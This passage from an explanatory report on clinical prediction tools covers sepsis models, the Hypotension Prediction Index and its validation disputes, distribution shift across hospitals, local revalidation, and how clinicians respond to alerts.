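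In the Tufts data, correct alerts occurred in 0.62 × 0.033 = 0.0205 of stays and false alerts in 0.124 × 0.967 = 0.1199. PPV is therefore 0.0205 / 0.1404, or 14.6%, which matches the reported 14.5% apart from rounding. If the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity where sepsis is half as common, the results per 10,000 hospitalisations would change as follows.

| | Prevalence 3.3% | Prevalence 1.65% |
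|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations with sepsis | 330 | 165 |
| Correct alerts | 205 | 102 |
| False alerts | 1,199 | 1,220 |
| All alerts | 1,404 | 1,322 |
| PPV | 14.6% | 7.7% |

Staff would answer almost as many alerts but find half as many septic patients. The AUROC would stay the same, because it compares patients with and without sepsis regardless of how many there are of each. The developers would have to raise specificity from 87.6% to about 94% to bring PPV back to 14.6% without losing sensitivity.

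The formula also helps explain why PPV was so much lower per prediction than per stay. Even when a patient develops sepsis during a long stay, only the predictions made in the eight hours before onset count as cases of the event, so the event is rarer among predictions than among patients.

In practice, sensitivity and specificity change along with prevalence. Among Tufts patients under 34, only 0.7% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, yet PPV was 22.9% because specificity was 99.2%. Specificity was that high because the model rarely flagged young patients, and its sensitivity was only 35%. Among patients over 69, prevalence was ten times higher at 7.0%, but PPV was only 13.7% because the model flagged about a third of those without sepsis. A hospital therefore cannot predict its own PPV by taking another hospital's sensitivity and specificity and changing only the prevalence.

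The same age groups show how the mix of patients affects the AUROC. It was 0.86 overall but 0.75 among patients over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases. The overall figure is higher partly because the model ranks elderly patients above young adults, which a doctor could do without it. A test that includes many emergency visits by young people will produce a higher AUROC than a test on older inpatients, for whom the alarm is mostly intended.

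### Leaving out the difficult moments

Tuttle and colleagues scored nearly every patient they had data on, but developers can test an alarm on a selection of moments that makes the task easier. Critics argue that this happened with the Hypotension Prediction Index, a program in a bedside monitor. The medical device company Edwards Lifesciences developed it and sold the product line to BD in 2024. The program analyses the shape of the pressure wave in a patient's artery, mostly during surgery, and displays a number from 0 to 100. Higher numbers mean a greater chance that blood pressure will soon be too low, and the default alarm goes off at 85. Hypotension here means a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for at least a minute.

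The 2018 study that introduced the index reported an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead. The index's developers had chosen two kinds of sample from stored recordings.

- A positive sample was the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes before a hypotensive event, whatever the pressure was at that moment.
- A negative sample was the midpoint of a 30-minute stretch in which pressure stayed above 75 mmHg throughout. The stretch also had to be at least 20 minutes away from any hypotensive event.

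They used no negative samples from patients whose pressure stayed around 70 mmHg without falling further. The review *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* reports that they also left out hypotension that followed interventions such as clamping a blood vessel or repositioning the patient. Hypotension of this kind is hard to predict from a pressure wave.

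Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) point out in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* that, under these rules, every negative sample has a pressure above 75 mmHg, so any sample below 75 must be positive. A program that raised an alarm whenever the current pressure was below 75 would therefore never raise a false alarm in this test. They compare this to removing everyone under 60 years old from the group without hypotension, after which a model could predict hypotension for every patient under 60 and never be wrong.

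An invented data set shows how large the effect can be. Four readings taken before hypotension are 68, 72, 74 and 80 mmHg, and five taken when none followed are 70, 73, 78, 85 and 90. If a lower pressure counts as a higher risk, current pressure ranks 14 of the 20 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.70. Removing the two readings below 75 that were not followed by hypotension leaves 12 pairs. The same predictor ranks 11 of them correctly, and the AUROC rises to 0.92. An alarm that sounds below 75 mmHg still catches three of the four events, but its false alarms fall from two to none.

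Enevoldsen and Vistisen ran a larger simulation and got the same result. They had become suspicious because a graph in the 2018 paper implied that, at some threshold, the index caught more than 60% of events with a specificity of about 100%. That would mean every alarm was correct, which they found hard to believe of any real alarm.

They also argued that the selection could have damaged the index itself, because the developers trained it on samples chosen in the same way. An algorithm trained on such data should learn that a pressure below 75 mmHg always leads to hypotension. Using other features of the pressure wave could then only worsen a perfect prediction, so the finished index might be little more than a transformed blood-pressure reading. This was speculation, since the algorithm is a trade secret.

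Most later validations did not settle the matter. Of the eight that Enevoldsen and Vistisen found, three used the 2018 rules, and three more had similarly shaped results but did not explain how they chose their negative samples. One study avoided the bias by taking both kinds of sample five to seven minutes before the outcome. Its AUROC of 0.77 is imprecise because it included only 77 hypotensive events.

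Neither that study nor the 2018 one could give a useful PPV, because the researchers chose how many events and non-events to collect, and that choice set the prevalence. The 2018 paper reported a PPV of 93.2% and the later study 12.6%, at different thresholds. Enevoldsen and Vistisen warn that neither figure is the probability of hypotension in a monitored patient.

### The index against the blood pressure itself

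Anaesthetists can already see the patient's blood pressure, so the index is useful only if it predicts better than the pressure does. The 2018 study compared the index with the change in pressure over a few minutes, which is a poor predictor, rather than with the pressure itself.

The developers replied in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (Davies, Sessler and colleagues, 2024). Five of the 14 authors were Edwards employees, and most of the others had received fees or research money from the company. They reanalysed recordings from 2,022 patients, first with the original selection and then with a "forward" analysis, in which they took every usable reading outside a hypotensive event and checked whether hypotension followed. With readings from a line in the artery, the AUROC for hypotension within five minutes fell from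 0.957 to 0.923. They concluded that the index predicts hypotension accurately with either method.

The original selection had inflated the AUROC by only about 0.03, which answers one criticism. The reply leaves the more important criticism unanswered, because current blood pressure had an AUROC of 0.932 in the same forward analysis.

Davies and colleagues defend the gap between 65 and 75 mmHg as a deliberate "grey zone", like those other diagnostic tests use for ambiguous results. They deny that the index learned to treat every pressure below 75 as a sign of hypotension, because at exactly 75 mmHg it can take any value from 7 to 98. Blood pressure is also not one of its 23 inputs, which are all combinations of waveform features. But a wide range of values at 75 mmHg does not show how the index behaves at 70, where the alleged bias would operate. Across their data, differences in pressure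 accounted for 77% of the variation in the index, and the remaining 23% did not raise its AUROC above that of pressure alone.

They also argue that blood pressure predicts its own later values only because successive readings of almost anything are similar. For example, a patient's heart rate predicted whether it would be below 60 beats per minute ten minutes later with an AUROC of 0.97. This is a good point, but it also weakens the case for the index. If high AUROCs are so easy to get with this kind of data, an AUROC of 0.92 is not impressive on its own, and only an improvement over blood pressure would be.

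Their most practical objection is that treating every patient whose pressure reaches 72 mmHg, the best cut-off in their data, would lead to overtreatment. Only 18% of readings at 72 were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes. They also calculated that the index sorted moments into risky and safe better than pressure did, by a net 7.6% if false alarms and missed events matter equally, and by 45% if avoiding false alarms matters ten times as much. But judging the risk of overtreatment requires knowing how often the index itself raises a false alarm.

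Two Dutch studies compared the index with mean arterial pressure. In *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension* (Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, 2024), 100 surgical patients were monitored with the index as well as ordinary equipment. The index's default alarm agreed with a simple threshold of 73 mmHg 97% of the time. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) analysed 448 hypotensive events in 91 patients whose clinicians could not see the index. Three of these researchers had also signed the developers' reply.

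| Comparison | Index | Blood pressure alone |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, 5 minutes ahead (Davies and colleagues) | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| AUROC, 15 minutes ahead (Davies and colleagues) | 0.926 | 0.932 |
| AUROC, within 5 minutes (Mulder and colleagues) | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| PPV of default alarm or 72 mmHg threshold (Mulder and colleagues) | 32% | 33% |
| PPV of immediate alert, threshold 72 mmHg (Rellum and colleagues) | 31% | 27% |
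| PPV of alert after 40 seconds, threshold 72 mmHg (Rellum and colleagues) | 56% | 50% |

The last two rows also show how much the definition of an alert matters. The monitor sounds an alert as soon as the index reaches 85, but it opens a warning window on the screen only if the index stays there for 40 seconds. These warnings had a PPV of 56%, about twice that of an ordinary pressure alarm, which goes off at once. When Rellum and colleagues applied the same 40-second delay to an alarm set at 72 mmHg, its PPV rose to 50%, and it missed no more events than the index and gave the same warning time. Most of the index's apparent advantage therefore came from the delay, which filters out brief dips in pressure.

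The 40-second warnings also came only 2.6 minutes before hypotension on average, although Edwards had developed the index to predict events up to 15 minutes ahead. Rellum and colleagues still see a case for using the index, because anaesthetists can buy it today, while current monitors do not offer a delayed pressure alarm. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *CON*, argue instead that the index needs revalidation or complete redevelopment before it can clearly beat a free alarm set between 70 and 75 mmHg. They also report that an erratum has since retracted the main conclusion of one published validation. The comparisons favour their view of the algorithm, though the delayed alarm remains a sensible feature.

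Prevalence affects this alarm's PPV just as it affects a sepsis model's. Van der Ven, Terwindt and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension in mechanically ventilated patients*, tested the index on 41 intensive-care patients with COVID-19, 93% of whom had at least one hypotensive event. At a threshold of 90, its PPV was 69%, about twice the figure for the default alarm in surgical patients. The PPV was higher partly because the threshold was higher and partly because hypotension was so frequent, with a median of 21 events per patient.

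### Trials of the index

An alarm that predicts no better than the blood pressure could still help patients if it made anaesthetists act sooner. Several randomised trials have tested this, and most found that patients spent less time with low blood pressure. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* (Felippe, Pinho and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 trials with 789 patients. Patients treated with the index spent on average about 16 fewer minutes below 65 mmHg than those who received standard care (95% confidence interval 7 to 26 minutes). Results varied widely between trials, so the average may not apply to any particular hospital.

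The largest trial in that analysis, a pilot study with 214 patients, found no reduction in hypotension. According to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, the trial's investigators suggested that anaesthetists had often ignored the alerts, or had not followed them because the alerts gave too little warning or the treatment instructions were too complicated.

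In most newer trials, low blood pressure was less common when staff used the index. In *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* (2025), patients having major face, ear, nose or throat surgery spent a median of 7 minutes below 65 mmHg with the index and 46 minutes with standard care. The index group also followed a set protocol for giving fluids and drugs, which may account for much of the difference. Enevoldsen and Vistisen had made a similar point about the earlier trials. An index can reduce hypotension without predicting anything if it makes staff pay more attention to blood pressure, and a pressure alarm at 75 mmHg might do the same.

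Minutes of low pressure are a surrogate for the outcomes patients care about. Patients whose pressure drops during surgery have more heart attacks, kidney injury and deaths afterwards, but the sickest patients are also the most likely to have low pressure. In *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, an editorial published alongside the 2022 critique, Wijeysundera, McIsaac and London (2022) wrote that it was still uncertain whether low pressure causes these complications. If low pressure is mostly a sign of illness, raising the pressure will not prevent them.

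Felippe and colleagues found no clear effect on kidney injury (risk ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.48 to 1.36), and the length of hospital stay did not differ. The trials included fewer than 800 patients, too few to rule out a worthwhile benefit or a moderate harm.

*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, with kidney injury as its main outcome. The trial randomised patients at 27 Spanish hospitals and one in Jordan, all of which had already used the index. Edwards played no part in it. In one group, anaesthetists gave fluids or drugs according to a protocol when the index rose above 80, and in the other they followed local practice. The analysis covered 917 patients having major planned abdominal operations.

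| Outcome | With the index (459 patients) | Standard care (458 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Received drugs to support blood pressure | 89.1% | 76.9% |
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 5 patients | 4 patients |

With the index, more patients received drugs to support their blood pressure, but no patient outcome clearly changed. This is weaker evidence against a benefit than the sample size suggests, because the investigators had planned to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%, and kidney injury was less common than they expected. The confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.54 to 1.49, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of nearly half to an increase of nearly half. There were only nine deaths, which is far too few to compare.

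The trial also did not record blood pressure during surgery or how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol, so it cannot show whether the index failed to reduce hypotension in these hospitals or reduced it without protecting the kidneys. *Year in Review 2025*, a survey of research in cardiac anaesthesia, describes a smaller trial in lung surgery that measured both hypotension and kidney injury. The index group had fewer and shorter episodes of hypotension, but kidney injury occurred in five of 75 patients with the index and three of 71 without it. These numbers are also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

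One patient outcome has improved in a trial of the index. *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* (2026) reports a study of 96 women having planned caesarean sections under spinal anaesthesia. Those in the index group had less hypotension and less nausea and vomiting. The patients were awake, and a fall in blood pressure is well known to cause nausea immediately, so hypotension is linked much more directly to nausea than to kidney injury days later.

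More treatment can also do harm. In one of the early trials that Enevoldsen and Vistisen describe, patients in the index group spent more time with high blood pressure. *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring* (2025), a retrospective study of major aortic surgery, found the same pattern, although this may be confounded. Better treatment of blood pressure may still prevent complications. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues point to an earlier trial in which anaesthetists set a pressure target for each patient, and fewer patients had organ dysfunction after surgery. That approach depended on choosing the right target, whereas the index predicts when pressure will fall below 65 mmHg, the same threshold for every patient.

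## Changes in patients, practice and data feeds

Even a fair test on past records shows only how a model performs at the hospital and in the years the records came from. When a hospital starts using the model, its patients may be sicker than those in the test, its staff may work differently, and the data may reach the model through different software. Researchers call these differences distribution shift. Some shifts barely affect a model while others make it useless, so it helps to define them separately.

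### Four ways the data can change

Let X stand for everything the record contains about a patient at a given moment, and Y for whether the event follows. How often each combination of findings and outcome occurs can be written in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y).

A predictive model is meant to estimate P(Y | X), the probability of the event given the findings. P(X | Y) is how common the findings are among patients with the event and among those without it.

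A change in who is admitted alters P(X). In spring 2020, American hospitals cancelled planned operations, so many fairly healthy surgical patients were no longer on the wards. If patients with the same findings still have the same risk, P(Y | X) has not changed and the model's individual probabilities remain correct. But a larger share of the remaining patients will be above the alarm threshold. The AUROC can also change, as with the age groups at Tufts.

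A change in how common the disease is alters P(Y). In the four-system validation of ESM v2, Wong and colleagues found sepsis in 2.2% of encounters at MetroHealth and 7.1% in Oregon. Suppose that septic patients looked the same at both places, and that patients without sepsis did too, so that P(X | Y) was equal. Bayes' theorem then gives

new odds = old odds × (odds of sepsis at the new hospital / odds of sepsis at the old one),

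where the odds are p / (1 − p). A patient with a correctly estimated risk of 10% at MetroHealth would have a risk of 27% in Oregon. The AUROC would stay the same, but the probabilities would be far too low until somebody corrected them.

When the relationship between findings and disease changes, P(Y | X) changes, so what the model learned is no longer true. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found that mortality from sepsis caused by COVID-19 at five Massachusetts hospitals fell from 33.4% in spring 2020 to 14.9% in late 2022. Mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5%. A model that had learned the early risk would have predicted roughly twice as many deaths as occurred among the later COVID-19 sepsis patients, unless other data in the record accounted for the fall.

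The relation can also differ between wards of one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine hospital services. In some services, white-cell count and creatinine, which doctors routinely use to look for sepsis, did not separate septic patients from the others. Only lactate was associated with sepsis in all nine. Some of these differences may come from small patient numbers in some services, which make any association harder to detect. Machine-learning models held up better across the services than scores with fixed rules.

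Finally, the data feed can change even when the patients and the disease stay the same. If f is the model, the test measured f(X), but in use the model computes f(g(X)), where g is how the feed alters the findings. For example, a doctor might order an antibiotic at 09:00 and cancel it at 11:00. A research database that keeps only the final version of the record would show no antibiotic, but a model running at 10:00 would receive the order.

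### Separating a year of change from a change of feed

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured how much of a model's drop in performance in live use came from the passage of time and how much from the data feed. The model predicted which inpatients at the University of Michigan would develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. They trained it on 175,934 admissions from 2013 to 2017, using 8,070 yes/no features such as drugs, test results and ward locations. It recalculated every patient's risk each day.

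The training data came from a research archive, which received data between a day and a week after staff entered them. Daily predictions needed newer data, so the team built a second feed with a delay of less than eight hours. The model ran on this feed in a silent deployment from July 2020 to June 2021.

Comparing the live result with the previous year's retrospective result would not have separated the effects of the two causes. So after the year ended, the researchers extracted the data on the patients from the live test again, this time from the archive.

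| Period | Source of data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to June 2020 | Archive | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Archive | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in time and the last two only in the feed, so the total gap in AUROC splits into two parts:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

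0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016.

The AUROC fell by 0.011, entirely because of the live data feed. The passage of a year that included much of the pandemic did not lower it. Although the drop in AUROC was small, PPV at a threshold fixed in advance fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, which means about 38 flagged patients per infection instead of 28.

To find the faulty data, the team took the first half of the live period, when the AUROC was 0.769, and replaced one group of features at a time with the archive's version. Replacing the drugs from the previous 90 days raised the AUROC to 0.787. Replacing current drugs raised it to 0.774, and replacing ward locations raised it to 0.772. Replacing vital signs or past diagnoses did not raise it.

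The drug data differed because staff change a drug's start and end dates as the treatment plan changes, and doctors often cancel orders. The model had learned from the archive, which mostly contains the records after these edits. The team switched from orders to records of doses actually given, which change less afterwards. Some laboratory results also get their "abnormal" flag up to a day late. Both feeds received the same ward location codes but processed them differently. Running the same processing software on both would fix this.

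These findings are more convincing than the exact split of the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the total gap is wide and includes zero (−0.033 to 0.056), because there were only 157 infections in the first year and 188 in the second. On archive data from 2018–19 the model had an AUROC of 0.794, so its AUROC had already changed by 0.016 between two years with no change of feed. The estimate for the feed is more reliable than a comparison between years, because both figures come from the same patients, but it was not statistically significant either. All of these results come from one model at one hospital.

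Calibration did worsen over time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and most of its rise came between the two years of archive data. But giving every patient the average risk of 0.7% would score about 0.007. The model's probabilities were therefore much too high in both years, partly because the researchers used each patient's highest daily prediction. The model could rank patients, but its output was not a reliable estimate of a patient's actual risk.

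### One model in nine hospitals

ESM v1 used the same weights everywhere, so differences in its performance between hospitals came from the patients, the staff or the data. Lyons and colleagues tested it on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for each hospital, which Lyons and colleagues later supplied.

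| Hospital | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUROC of ESM v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that the model may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less ill.

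The formulas support their explanation, because a higher rate of sepsis cannot lower the AUROC by itself. The patients with sepsis, or those without it, must also have looked different. For example, someone having chemotherapy can have a fever, a fast pulse and abnormal blood counts without sepsis, so sepsis is harder for the model to detect in a hospital with many such patients.

The pattern depends heavily on hospitals A and B, though. Among the other seven, AUROC has little relation to the sepsis rate. Nine hospitals are also too few to tell whether cancer, other illnesses or something unrecorded caused the differences in AUROC.

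Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with the two Michigan studies of ESM v1 and got a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), compared with Epic's own range of 0.76 to 0.83. Nine of the 11 sites came from one study, and the two Michigan studies probably share patients, so the evidence is narrower than it looks from the total of 922,754 encounters. Almost all the variation between sites (99.7%) was beyond what chance would produce, so an average is a poor guide to the AUROC at any one hospital. Tuttle and colleagues found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations, although part of that spread comes from different ways of testing the model.

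Epic replied in a statement to TechTarget for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. It said hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients, and pointed to the four-system validation of ESM v2. It also said it already advises customers to validate models locally.

The newer version does perform better, as Epic says. But ESM v1 reached 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients in that validation, so comparing ESM v2's figures with the pooled 0.65 exaggerates the improvement. Even with the model trained at each hospital, none of them could have used another's threshold. The score that identified 60% of septic patients was 14 at one system and 37 at another.

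### Models that held up

Other models have kept their performance in new hospitals. Epic's Deterioration Index estimates the risk that a ward patient will die or need intensive care. Across 15 sites, Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 they calculated from Epic's own figures. Individual results still ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

Sepsis Watch is a neural network that Duke University trained on its own patients from 2014 and 2015 and has used in routine care since 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments in Ohio. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96, compared with 0.88 on held-out patients at Duke. So a sepsis model can still perform well in another state, several years later and during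 a pandemic.

However, the AUROC did not show which department would benefit most. The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* also compares the departments at thresholds that give each a PPV of 20%.

| Emergency department | AUROC | Sensitivity at a PPV of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Akron City Hospital | 0.919 | 76% |
| Barberton hospital | 0.906 | 71% |
| Wadsworth, without a hospital | 0.928 | 61% |
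| Green, without a hospital | 0.960 | 27% |

The department with the best AUROC would have caught the smallest share of its septic patients for the same proportion of false alerts. Sepsis was probably rarer there, so the same PPV required a higher threshold. The test also used stored records, so it did not check a live data feed like the one that caused trouble in Michigan. All but one author worked at Duke or at a company called Cohere Med, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

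Intensive-care models often perform worse at hospitals other than the one where they were developed. *Pacmed Critical*, a certified European product, estimates the risk that a patient will die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. Its developers built it at one Amsterdam hospital, where its AUROC was 0.78. When de Hond, Kant and colleagues tested it in Leiden, its AUROC was 0.72 (*Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, 2023).

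The two groups of patients were similar in age, need for drugs to support blood pressure, and how often they died or returned (4.9% in Amsterdam and 5.7% in Leiden). But Leiden had more planned surgery, and the hospitals used different record systems and recorded some findings at different rates. A buyer who compared only the basic descriptions of the patients would have had little reason to expect the drop.

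Retraining on Leiden data raised the AUROC to 0.79. A version trained only on patients up to 2015 did just as well on those from 2018 and 2019, so performance within Leiden held up over time. The retrained versions also had extra features, such as the patient's medical specialty, and some of the gain may come from those rather than the local data. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* notes that most new risk models do worse on outside samples and that local retraining might help.

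AUROC can stay stable despite a change that staff would notice. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals. The models were trained on earlier years and tested on stored records up to 2021, to imitate several years of use. No AUROC changed significantly between years. The same developers had previously tested such models in live use, where the average AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.948 on past records.

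But at one of the hospitals, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. The model missed about the same proportion of cases as before, so PPV must have fallen by almost a third. The rise began before the pandemic, and the authors think the cause was that each patient's record contained more entries every year. Records also grew at the other hospital, but its sepsis alert rate did not change. Based on net benefit, the authors judged that the models were as useful overall as before, but nurses who answer the alerts might find them less useful. The authors also scored each stay at discharge, without a time of onset, so their AUROCs are weak evidence of how well the models give early warning.

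### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused the sepsis model, ESM v1, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. To see whether other hospitals had the same problem, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four health systems, with at most one per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals' timelines by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

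| | Three weeks before first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The researchers attribute the higher share to cancelled operations and sicker patients. If the hospitals had lost only patients who would never have triggered an alert, the 953 alerts in the table would have been spread over 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. Cancelled operations can therefore explain, at most, roughly the rise from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise, and the whole 43% increase in the number of alerts, must have come from patients who were new or sicker, or whom the model scored differently.

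The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Many may have been, since Shappell and colleagues found sepsis caused by the virus in 28% of hospital stays with COVID-19. But Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, which is mainly treated with antibiotics. A correct alert could therefore still prompt the wrong treatment. The share of patients with an alert rose at most of the larger hospitals, but the change varied among the smaller ones.

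### Testing again at every hospital

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023) that passing a test at one or a few outside hospitals cannot show that a model will work at all the others. Researchers often choose those hospitals because their data are available, not because they resemble the places that will use the model. Many models also rely on how a hospital works, not just on biology. If a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, that result would need explaining.

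They propose that each hospital test the model on its own past records, run it silently, adjust it with data from the silent period, and repeat the test at intervals for as long as the model is in use. Software companies already monitor and update their models this way. The results from Leiden and the nine hospitals support testing locally, and the rising alert rate in Germany supports repeating the test.

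The obvious objection to adapting a model locally is cost. Valan and colleagues note that it takes expertise, staff and computing power, which a small hospital may not have. Patel and colleagues tell hospitals to budget for validation and monitoring, but that advice doesn't help hospitals that lack the money. A model that works without retraining, as Sepsis Watch apparently did in Ohio, has an advantage for these hospitals.

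Small samples are a harder problem. Youssef and colleagues say that even a little local data can help to adjust a model. That may be true, but checking the adjusted model takes more data. A year-long silent test at Michigan, which has over 1,000 beds, included 188 infections and gave an AUROC of 0.767, with a confidence interval of about 0.03 on either side. A hospital a tenth of that size would have about 19 infections in a year, and its interval would be roughly 0.10 on either side, too wide to distinguish a good year from a serious decline.

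Collecting data for longer helps only up to a point. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for adapting ESM v2, and a hospital with 8,000 a year would need more than four years to reach that number. By then, its oldest records might not reflect its current patients and practices. *Longitudinal Model Shifts* describes the same trade-off between having enough data and having recent data. Once staff act on the alerts, using the model also changes the records. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* notes that this complicates retraining Sepsis Watch.

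Small hospitals can still do some of this monitoring with few resources. Counting alerts requires no diagnoses and no long wait for outcomes, and it would have revealed the German increase and the surge of 2020. Comparing the live feed with the stored record of the same patients, as the Michigan team did, can reveal faulty data even when there are too few infections to measure an AUROC. For the AUROC, a small hospital will probably have to rely on tests at similar hospitals, so external validation is still worth doing.

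Youssef and colleagues also expect local validation to capture how staff at each hospital interpret and use a model's output. A silent run cannot do this, because nobody sees the output.

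## How clinicians respond to alerts and recommendations

When staff see a model's output, its effect on patients depends on what they do with it. Suppose a model is right for 80% of patients and doctors working alone are right for 85%. These two figures do not determine how often the doctors will be right when they use the model.

Suppose doctors alone are right about 80% of patients on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has sepsis, and a model alone is right about 85%. Suppose also that doctors keep their opinion whenever the model agrees with it. If the doctors and the model are never wrong about the same patient, they are both right about 65% of patients and disagree about the other 35%. The accuracy of doctors using the model could then be anywhere from 65%, if they settle every disagreement incorrectly, to 100%, if they settle every one correctly. Their accuracy therefore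 depends on how often they and the model are wrong about the same patients, and on how well they can tell which of the two is wrong when they disagree.

### Four cases

The model can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow or override it. The table shows how many patients fall into each of the four combinations for two invented models, each used by the same doctors on 1,000 patients.

| Case | Final decision | Model A | Model B |
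|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, clinician follows | Right | 760 | 855 |
| Model right, clinician overrides | Wrong | 40 | 45 |
| Model wrong, clinician follows | Wrong | 50 | 80 |
| Model wrong, clinician overrides | Right | 150 | 20 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | | 80% | 90% |
| Joint accuracy | | 91% | 87.5% |

Model B is more accurate, but the doctors make better decisions with model A. They follow 95% of correct outputs from either model. The difference is that they catch 75% of A's mistakes and only 20% of B's. This could happen if A's mistakes are obvious at the bedside, while B fails on patients who also puzzle the doctors. It could also happen if the doctors stop checking B because it is usually right. As a formula,

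joint accuracy = m × F + (1 − m) × O,

where m is the model's accuracy, F the share of its correct outputs that clinicians follow, and O the share of its wrong outputs that they override. Retrospective evaluation can estimate m. It cannot estimate F or O, because no clinician saw the output.

Clinicians over-rely on a model when they follow a wrong output and under-rely on it when they override a correct one. Over-reliance is called automation bias when people accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. When there are more than two options, as in most diagnosis, a doctor can also reject a wrong suggestion but choose another wrong answer, so the joint accuracy of doctor and model is lower than the formula gives.

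### How staff answered one sepsis alert

The best data on clinicians' responses to a sepsis alert come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins University developed with the company Bayesian Health. Five hospitals in and around Maryland introduced the system between April 2018 and May 2019. By March 2020, it had screened 469,419 patient encounters and flagged 31,591 (6.7%). Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that TREWS caught 82% of the 9,805 encounters that the researchers later identified as sepsis.

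TREWS puts an icon beside the patient's name. A doctor or advanced practitioner who clicks on it sees the reasons for the alert and can record whether the patient has sepsis. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of flagged encounters (53% within one hour and 73% within three) and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

Johns Hopkins clinicians confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts on patients who met the later definition of sepsis. The published counts imply that they also confirmed about 25% of the alerts on patients who did not. They were much more selective than staff in the hypothetical hospital used for the deaths-averted formula, who acted on half of all alerts, whether correct or false. Some of the gap between 71% and 25% may be circular, because acting on an alert can help a patient meet the definition of sepsis, as with ESM v2.

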